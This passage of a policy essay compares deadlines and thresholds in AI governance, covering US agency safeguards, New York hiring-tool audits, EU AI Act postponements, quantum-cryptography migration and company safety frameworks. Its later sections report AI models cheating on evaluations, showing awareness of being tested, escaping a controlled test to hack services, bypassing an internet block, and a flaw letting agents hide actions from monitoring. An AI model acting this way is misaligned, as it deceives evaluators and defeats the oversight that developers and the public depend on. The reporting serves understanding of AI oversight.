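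In the executive orders, agencies met more of the requirements that had a deadline and a specific product, such as a report within 90 days. This is weak evidence that the deadlines helped, because a published report is much easier to find than a change in how an agency plans its budget. Under the act of Congress, agencies met none of the four requirements that had deadlines. One required agencies to publish plans for following new guidance from OMB, the White House's budget office, but OMB hadn't issued the guidance.

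One of the orders required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. OMB issued the instructions about 16 months late and gave agencies until May 2021. By November 2022, only five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan had done so. The five included the Department of Energy, which had filled in the template by writing "None" in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had listed 11 laws that gave it some authority over AI and four regulatory actions it planned to take.

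The other order required agencies to list their uses of AI and plan how to correct any that conflicted with its principles. The lists were due by March 2022, but eight months later only 17 of 78 agencies had published one, counting each department and its branches as one agency. Some of the others may have had no AI to list, and the instructions didn't specify whether to publish an empty list. But the housing department published an empty list even though an earlier government-commissioned report had identified uses of AI there. Agencies would not have planned corrections for uses they left off their lists.

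### The safeguards due in April 2026

In April 2025 OMB went beyond inventories and told agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. Agencies had 365 days to document that they had done so, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They had to stop using any tool that did not meet the requirements, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

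The safeguards include testing before use, an assessment of likely impact, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way to appeal. Many of these mitigate harm without repairing the tool. An appeal process, for example, helps someone harmed by a faulty tool, but the tool may keep making the same mistake. Testing could lead to a repair if someone acts on the results, and withdrawing a tool removes the hazard.

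After the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, a news site asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares their answers with their latest inventories:

| Agency | What it did or claimed | What was unfinished or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed nine compliance fields for each of 90 high-impact uses; retired or rolled back four others | How well the safeguards work |
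| Labor | Claimed to have paused or ended every use that fell short | How many it stopped |
| NASA | Claimed to have safeguards on its one high-impact use | Monitoring plan and independent review both incomplete |
| State | Retired one pilot; met some requirements for two other uses | No information about appeals for either |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | Whether the first classification was wrong |
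| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use didn't meet all the requirements |

Veterans Affairs offers the best evidence that the systems themselves changed. If it had 94 high-impact uses before the deadline, it retired about 4% of them. The timing suggests that the rule contributed, although agencies drop software for many other reasons. The 90 that stayed include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department filled in every field for all 90, but we would need the tools' error rates from before and after the deadline to know whether patients are safer.

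The Energy Department's reclassification had the same effect on the figures as the Defense Department's shrinking list of Y2K systems, because a tool that is no longer classed as high-impact no longer needs the safeguards. The Energy Department may well have been right to reclassify the two uses, which included Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. Most people who use it for tasks like shortening an email aren't making decisions about anyone's benefits. But the department could meet its obligations without changing the software.

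An agency that can't apply a safeguard can also give itself a waiver, which it has to report to OMB and disclose publicly. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it describes excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, from independent review, even though the Energy Department hadn't classified the tool as high-impact. We would expect few waivers if agencies could meet the requirements without much trouble, but also if they couldn't, because reclassifying a tool is probably easier than explaining to OMB why it should go without a safeguard.

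The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce neither replied nor posted an update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A false match there could do much more harm than a bad search result at Los Alamos. A partial government shutdown had left the department with limited staff for more than 50 days, which may explain the missing paperwork. But agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024, under the previous administration. The five departments may have had the safeguards in place by April, but there was no public evidence of it.

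### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, after two postponements. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The main result is the "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is

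$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8.$$

US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with this law, though it might be breaking others. The law therefore set a deadline for the audit report but not for any repair.

#### Looking for the reports

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students look for the reports in October and November 2023. The students posed as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, ending up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York.

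The 95% of employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have a tool outside the law's scope, might have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many others should.

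The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

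Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result, much as companies did with their Y2K disclosures. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

#### Reading the reports

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every report they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations, some of which sell the tools. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

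Many of the ratios are less informative than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 30 applicants didn't give their sex. The auditor leaves those 30 out and reports a ratio of 0.9 for women. But if all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 130 women, and the ratio is 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in a worst case like this, which they consider unlikely. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the rest.

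A few audits had no clear connection to real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors gave made-up applicants scores from a random-number generator. Scores from a fair generator will be about the same on average for men and women, however biased the hiring tool is.

The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year. Even where they had both years, they couldn't tell whether anyone had improved the tool, because the reports didn't identify the software version and some of the later ones seemed to use data from the same period as the first. A ratio that rose from 0.75 to 0.85 could reflect a better tool or a different group of applicants.

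The best evidence of a real change is a single company's reply to Wright and colleagues. The company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. This protected New York applicants from any bias in the tools, but not applicants elsewhere, and nobody had to measure whether the people deciding in New York were any fairer than the tools.

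#### Checking the reports

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and until recently it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

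If all 17 were real violations, the department missed about 94% of them, so an employer faced little risk in publishing a defective audit and even less in publishing none. The Comptroller's staff also read documents rather than testing the software, so they would have missed a biased tool whose paperwork was in order.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. Enforcement could therefore become much stricter, and the low numbers from 2023 and 2024 may not reliably predict what employers will do next.

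The city must also publish an annual list of its own algorithmic tools, and the March 2026 list was the longest yet. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report what they use. The longer list could reflect more honest reporting, more use of AI or both.

### The promises made in Seoul

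Companies have also set deadlines for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. About 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the Paris summit, counting a draft from xAI.

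The promise did not prompt all 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published one before the Seoul summit. That leaves about nine that the deadline might have prompted. Several of these, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, came out in the first ten days of February 2025. The timing strongly suggests that the companies were finishing just before the deadline, which is fairly good evidence that the deadline got the documents written.

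It is much weaker evidence about the models. The companies promised to decide which risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. But each company chose its own limits, and the promise was voluntary, with no inspector or penalty. A company could also publish a framework without changing any model it was already selling, because a framework mainly describes what the company will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. xAI's draft applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop.

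xAI also promised a revised version within three months. It published one in August 2025, about three months late, and no regulator had the power to fine it for the delay. The eight or so companies that had published nothing by the Paris summit were in much the same position.

A published framework gives outsiders something to check, even if critics could call it paperwork. If a company has written that it will test every major model before release, a journalist can ask for the results. Without a framework, the company could skip the tests without breaking a promise.

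### The European Union's changing dates

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the worst violations. Its requirements take effect on different dates, and in 2026 the EU postponed the two main dates for "high-risk" systems.

| Duty | Original date | Date since the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
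| Rules for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the systems. The EU said it delayed these requirements mainly because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and because many member states hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed that the requirements apply a set period after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final law has only the fixed dates.

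The EU's postponement is understandable. Companies trying to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require, and might have had to redo much of the work. Some would have produced long compliance documents without making anyone safer.

The EU gave every company extra time regardless of its progress, which rewarded those that had done nothing and gives them a reason to expect another delay. When Congress postponed the deadline for automatic train braking, by contrast, railroads had to install their equipment before they could get the full extension.

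The delay also lets some systems avoid the rules altogether. In general, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its maker later significantly changes its design. Systems for public authorities get extra time instead of an exemption. A company that launches a hiring tool for private employers in early 2027 may therefore never have to meet the high-risk rules for that version. In the earlier example of a firm betting on postponement, waiting was far more attractive when postponement removed the duty than when it only delayed it.

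When the duties begin, the makers of most systems in the hiring and credit group will assess their own compliance. National authorities will be able to inspect systems afterwards, but if they have as much trouble as New York's department did, the makers' own files may be the main evidence for several years.

The bans are already enforceable. They leave companies little room to comply only on paper, because a company can satisfy a ban on social scoring only by not doing it. But it is very hard to count the practices that companies quietly dropped before February 2025, or to distinguish them from practices that no company in Europe was planning.

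The duties for general-purpose models are also in force, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Many of the duties require documentation, such as a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, which would be a much better check than reading the company's account. It has had its full powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

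### When compulsory plans change something

The best argument that compliance plans are more than paperwork is that writing one can make people look at things they had ignored. A manager who has to list every AI tool may find one that nobody needs, and a manager who has to describe how applicants can appeal may notice that applicants have no way to do so.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production and write its own goals and procedures. The states didn't tell factories how much to reduce pollution or how to do it. These rules are quite close to an order to write an AI safety framework.

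Bennear compared changes in pollution at these factories with changes at factories in other states. The planning rules seem to have cut releases of toxic chemicals by roughly 30% relative to factories without the rules, and the factories that had to plan were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study, used differences in when states adopted such programmes and also found strong evidence that they can affect pollution. The two studies' broadly similar results make it harder to dismiss planning as useless.

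However, both studies used figures that the factories reported themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* acknowledges that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A factory that uses slightly less of a chemical can also drop below the reporting threshold, so its recorded releases fall to zero while its real ones barely change. Some of the 30% may therefore be a change in reporting. The states also chose to adopt the rules and may have tightened other environmental policies at about the same time.

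The fading has several possible explanations. Managers may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them, or they may have started copying the previous year's plan. Factories elsewhere may also have caught up, in which case the rules brought improvements forward by several years without adding many in the long run. Those earlier improvements could still have considerable benefits for people living near the factory.

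A factory that wastes less of a chemical has to buy less of it, so when it writes a plan it can find changes that pay for themselves. Most users of AI lack this advantage. An employer that discovers bias in its hiring software may face the cost of a new tool and the risk of a lawsuit, so it has less reason to look hard for bias. AI tools also change much faster than factories, so an improvement that would last six years in a chemical plant might last only until the next software update in an AI tool.

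Bennear could at least measure pounds of chemicals. A similar test of the federal safeguards would need a figure for each tool, such as how often Mobile Fortify matched a photograph to the wrong person before and after April 2026.

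## Risks with no known date: quantum computers and advanced AI

In January 2000 many US officials expected computer security to be the government's next problem on the scale of Y2K, though most agreed that it had no set deadline and no clear threat. In Nextgov's *Lessons learned*, Clay Hollister, chief information officer at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, called the threat "vaporous" because nobody knew what form an attack would take, who would make it or when. An official at another agency wanted a security chief like John Koskinen, who had led the Y2K work, but the Clinton administration did not intend to appoint one.

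Quantum computers and advanced AI pose risks with no known date. Cryptographers already know how to protect data against quantum computers, so officials can set a date for the repair. Nobody has a repair that would cover the whole risk from AI, so it is much harder to say what a deadline should require.

### Three hazards compared

| | Y2K | Code-breaking quantum computers | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
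| Known date | Yes, 1 January 2000 | No | No |
| Known fault | Yes, two-digit years | Yes, common encryption methods that such a machine could break | Partly; some faults come to light only after an incident |
| Known repair | Yes | Yes, new encryption methods | Only for parts of the problem |
| Test before the event | Yes, by setting clocks forward | Partly; nobody can yet attack the new methods with a large quantum computer | Partly; a model may behave differently in a test |
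| Adversary | No | Yes | Yes, people who misuse models and possibly the models themselves |
| Changing hazard | Hardly | Slowly | With each new model |
| Clear end | Mostly, in early 2000 | Partly, once owners have replaced the old methods and old secrets no longer matter | No |

For advanced AI, the lack of a known repair probably matters more than the lack of a known date. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, an order to make it safe by June will tend to produce a plan, a test report or a policy instead of a safe model. Some parts of the AI problem do have known repairs, such as closing a security hole in the network where a company tests its models, and a regulator could set ordinary deadlines for those.

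An adversary makes partial repairs less valuable. Suppose an organisation has repaired 95 of its 100 machines. A Y2K fault would disable at most the other five, but an intruder can look for one of those five and use it to reach the rest.

Testing is also less informative when an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Y2K staff could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and showed considerable awareness of the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that this misbehaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if a future model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a deadline day on which nothing breaks.

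### A known repair with an unknown date

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key over an open line. It depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, but no known machine is large enough yet.

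The repair is to replace the vulnerable methods with ones based on problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for such methods in August 2024, including ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys. The replacements could have faults too. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, another candidate replacement, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

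An attacker doesn't need to wait for the machine to begin. He can record encrypted messages today, store them and read them once he has one. So the date by which an owner should finish the repair depends on how long the data has to stay secret, as Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, pointed out. *Getting Started With Quantum Security & PQC*, an online guide, gives the usual form of Mosca's inequality. An organisation is in trouble if

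$$X + Y > Q,$$

where $X$ is the number of years the data must stay secret, $Y$ is the number of years the migration will take, and $Q$ is the number of years until attackers have the machine.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate, and will face a code-breaking machine in 15 years. A record it sends in year 4 has to stay secret until year 14, so that record is safe. A record it sends in year 6 has to stay secret until year 16, and an attacker who kept a copy can read it a year too early. The hospital goes on using the old encryption until year 7, so everything it sends between year 5 and year 7 is exposed:

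$$10 + 7 - 15 = 2 \text{ years of data.}$$

If the hospital migrated in five years instead, it would expose nothing. If it waited three years before starting, it would expose five years of data. If its data had to stay secret for 30 years, anything sent in the past 15 years that someone had recorded would become readable before those 30 years were up, and no later repair could change that.

Digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update comes from its maker, are different because an attacker generally needs a working quantum computer to forge one. So $X$ is zero, and the owner only has to finish the work before such a computer arrives. Engineers could therefore treat new methods for agreeing on keys as urgent and take more time over signatures. A cryptography engineer quoted in the Hacker News discussion *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing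 timelines* had been drafting an article with that advice. He abandoned it because there wouldn't be enough time if the work had to be finished by 2029 instead of 2035.

#### Planning for a range of dates

Nobody knows $Q$, and it is a mistake to put an average in its place. Suppose experts give these (invented) chances:

| Years until the machine | Chance | Years of data the hospital exposes |
|---|---|---|
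| 10 | 20% | 7 |
| 15 | 50% | 2 |
| 25 | 30% | 0 |

If arrival took the average of 17 years, the hospital would be just in time, since its 10 years of secrecy plus 7 of migration also total 17. Across all the cases, however, it exposes an average of 2.4 years of data, because a late arrival in one case doesn't undo the exposure from an early arrival in another. An owner with valuable secrets should therefore plan for a date well before the one experts think most likely.

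#### Where the official dates come from

In 2022 a White House memorandum set a goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible from federal systems by 2035. NIST's 2024 draft plan would discourage the most common older cryptographic methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) told organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, migrate the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035.

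These dates depend heavily on how long the work takes. NIST noted in its draft that going from a finished standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Allowing for that time is a sensible way to choose a date that organisations can meet, but the date may still be too late. An organisation that migrates in 2035 will have sent data under the old methods until then. If that data must stay secret for 10 years, 2035 is early enough only if a quantum computer that can break those methods arrives in 2045 or later. For systems that migrate in 2031, that year is 2041.

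So an organisation could meet every official deadline and still lose its secrets. Regulators set the dates and can postpone them if too many organisations are late. They could also bring the dates forward if they came to share the engineer's view about 2029, but organisations that had only just started would struggle to meet the earlier dates.

Here too, organizations may comply only on paper. American agencies must send the White House a yearly list of their vulnerable systems, which helps them plan but does not itself protect any data. Checking the repair is easier than it was for Y2K, at least on public websites, because an outsider can connect to a server and see whether it accepts the new encryption methods. But this check has the same weakness as the early test of IPv6, the newer internet address standard, which federal agencies could pass without using IPv6. A server that accepts a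 new method may still use an old one with every visitor whose software is out of date.

There may be no clear moment when everyone learns whether the repairs were good enough. Y2K faults tended to appear in January 2000, but a government that built the first quantum computer able to break codes would have good reason to keep it secret.

### How a capability threshold works

For AI, several companies have replaced the date with a capability threshold. The procedure has four steps:

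1. The developer picks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers, and describes the level at which it would need stronger safeguards.
2. Staff or outside testers measure the model, trying to draw out everything it can do.
3. They compare the result with the threshold.
4. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer applies the promised safeguards. If those aren't good enough, it stops training the model or doesn't release it.

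METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies that roughly follow this pattern. The policies generally call for tests during training, before release and after release, and they set conditions for halting if safeguards are insufficient. Developers can also change the policies as they learn more about the risks.

The main attraction of a threshold is that safeguards become due when AI reaches it, however long that takes. Nobody has to halt for a danger that hasn't arrived, and a legislature doesn't have to meet to bring the safeguards forward if AI improves quickly.

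A threshold still has to leave time to build the safeguards. As an invented example, suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, the safeguards take six months to build, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months. That length will grow by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, in six months, so the developer should start building the safeguards when models can handle tasks of about 8.5 hours. A developer who sets the threshold at 24 hours will have to halt for six months or carry on without the safeguards. As in Mosca's inequality, the problem is preparation that takes longer than the hazard takes to arrive.

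#### Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

A threshold also requires a reliable measurement. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model could complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

METR detected more cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, but it also tried two other scoring methods. The table compares its results with an invented threshold of 24 hours.

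| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Compared with 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, though the interval includes 24 |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, though the interval includes 24 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

Whether the developer has to act depends entirely on how cheating is scored. Counting a stolen answer as a success overstates the model's programming skill, because the model didn't do the task. Counting it as a failure may understate that skill, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

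METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It didn't believe the model met OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well have been right, but experts reached this view by judgement rather than by comparing a number with a limit.

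A developer could reduce the problem by committing to a scoring method before anyone knows which result it would favour. It could also agree to act whenever the top of the interval passes the threshold. Under METR's usual scoring, that rule would have required action here, because the top of the interval was 40 and the threshold was 24. The rule would also cause more false alarms, and developers who face them often will be tempted to raise the threshold.

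The testers also need to be free to report bad news. METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR did not change its conclusions as a result. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

### What happened to the promises in 2026

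Companies have kept some of their promises about thresholds and weakened others. Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is similar to a regulator postponing a deadline because too many firms are late, except that the company changed its own obligation.

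Anthropic's reason for this exception was understandable. If one company stops and the rest continue, less careful developers may release models that are just as dangerous. But a rule with this exception is least likely to apply when competition is closest, which is when companies are most likely to neglect safety.

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks worked better. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level meant stronger safeguards, and OpenAI began a limited release two days after the announcement. The threshold delayed some of the work on Astra and changed how OpenAI released it, but didn't stop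 the release.

#### Four slowdowns

OpenAI also slowed its own work three times in the second half of the year, and Anthropic did so once. OpenAI's slowdowns involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic's involved pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| When | What the company delayed | Reason | Condition for going ahead |
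|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Harder test environments and wider monitoring |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Smaller runs, checks on safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training got limited internet access | Fixes after trial escapes by AI agents; no live internet |
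| November to January at least | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |

Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers intend. The August pauses came after OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test in July and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The pauses were partial; Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and other research continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also links the pauses to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, so the threshold seems to have had some influence on training before the formal announcement.

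In September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to get past a block on internet access. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, dates this to 20 September. OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days and, during the pause, had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some of the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training.

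The company repaired real faults, some of which it found only because it stopped and looked. It is harder to know whether 11 days was long enough. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

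Anthropic's delay is the only one of the four that didn't follow an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

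Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day training starts. But in an October document for investors, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic moved something.

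Incidents, early warnings and managers' judgement mattered more in starting the four pauses than model scores did. No pause began because a score crossed a line at which the company had promised to stop. The companies also decided for themselves when they had met the conditions for restarting, and they set no clear length apart from the two-week pause and Anthropic's minimum of six weeks.

### The case for calendar dates

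In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories didn't agree, but the leading companies did not pause.

A pause with fixed dates has a considerable advantage over a threshold, because nobody has to measure how capable a model is. The start and end are clear, and if every developer stops at once, none of them loses ground to the others. A dated pause also lets people act before they understand the hazard well, which may be necessary if the first clear evidence would be a disaster.

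Lifland (2026) argues more strongly for stopping in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country won't be enough. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

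In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He does think developers should slow down. Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. A modest slowdown by the leading companies could be enough if the work takes a year, but if it takes ten, they would need China's cooperation or would eventually lose their lead.

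A pause of fixed length also needs a rule for what happens when it ends. After six months, developers may understand safety no better than before, particularly if they spend the time preparing larger training runs. A condition like the one Congress attached to the railroads' extension would require developers to show specific progress before resuming, though somebody would have to measure that progress.

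#### Short waits and repeated audits

Amodei has outlined a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait would start again with every such model. Safety research would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. The rule is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people taking part.

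Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the proposed wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six more generations of models to become decisive. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law.

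Even 84 days probably overstates the slowdown. UNN reports that a METR study found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the company gave up all that help for 14 days, it would fall about a week behind. But it gives up only the help of its newest model and can keep using the previous one. The rule could matter more later, if new models speed up research much more than old ones do. For now, it may be most useful as a test of whether a company can enforce such a rule on itself.

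Recurring audits are another way to use dates for an open-ended risk, as Illinois plans to do from 2028. The dates are set for inspections rather than for the hazard itself. Developers have to show every year that their safeguards work, which suits a hazard that keeps changing. They also gain less from a postponement, since another audit will follow soon.

But AI may change too fast for a yearly audit. Tech Trenches lists an Anthropic release on 22 September 2026 and two more seven weeks later, on 9 November. An auditor who came every January would miss several models and examine others after they had been replaced. Amodei would therefore require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases one.

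The audits need auditors who can test models and the systems around them, and penalties for companies that hide bad results. New York's audits of hiring software had few of these features. A legislature would also have to keep its deadlines when companies complained that they weren't ready, which the European Union didn't do with its rules for high-risk AI.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators access to their systems without a legal deadline. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can access unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. For example, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

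This is a large improvement on reading a company's own policy, but it has limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. The blogger welcomes the evaluations but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

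### The case for shared thresholds

Many of the problems with thresholds in 2026 arose because each company had its own. Thresholds would work better if every leading developer faced the same ones, since a company that stopped wouldn't fall behind the others. On 30 November 2026, both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders proposed moving toward shared thresholds.

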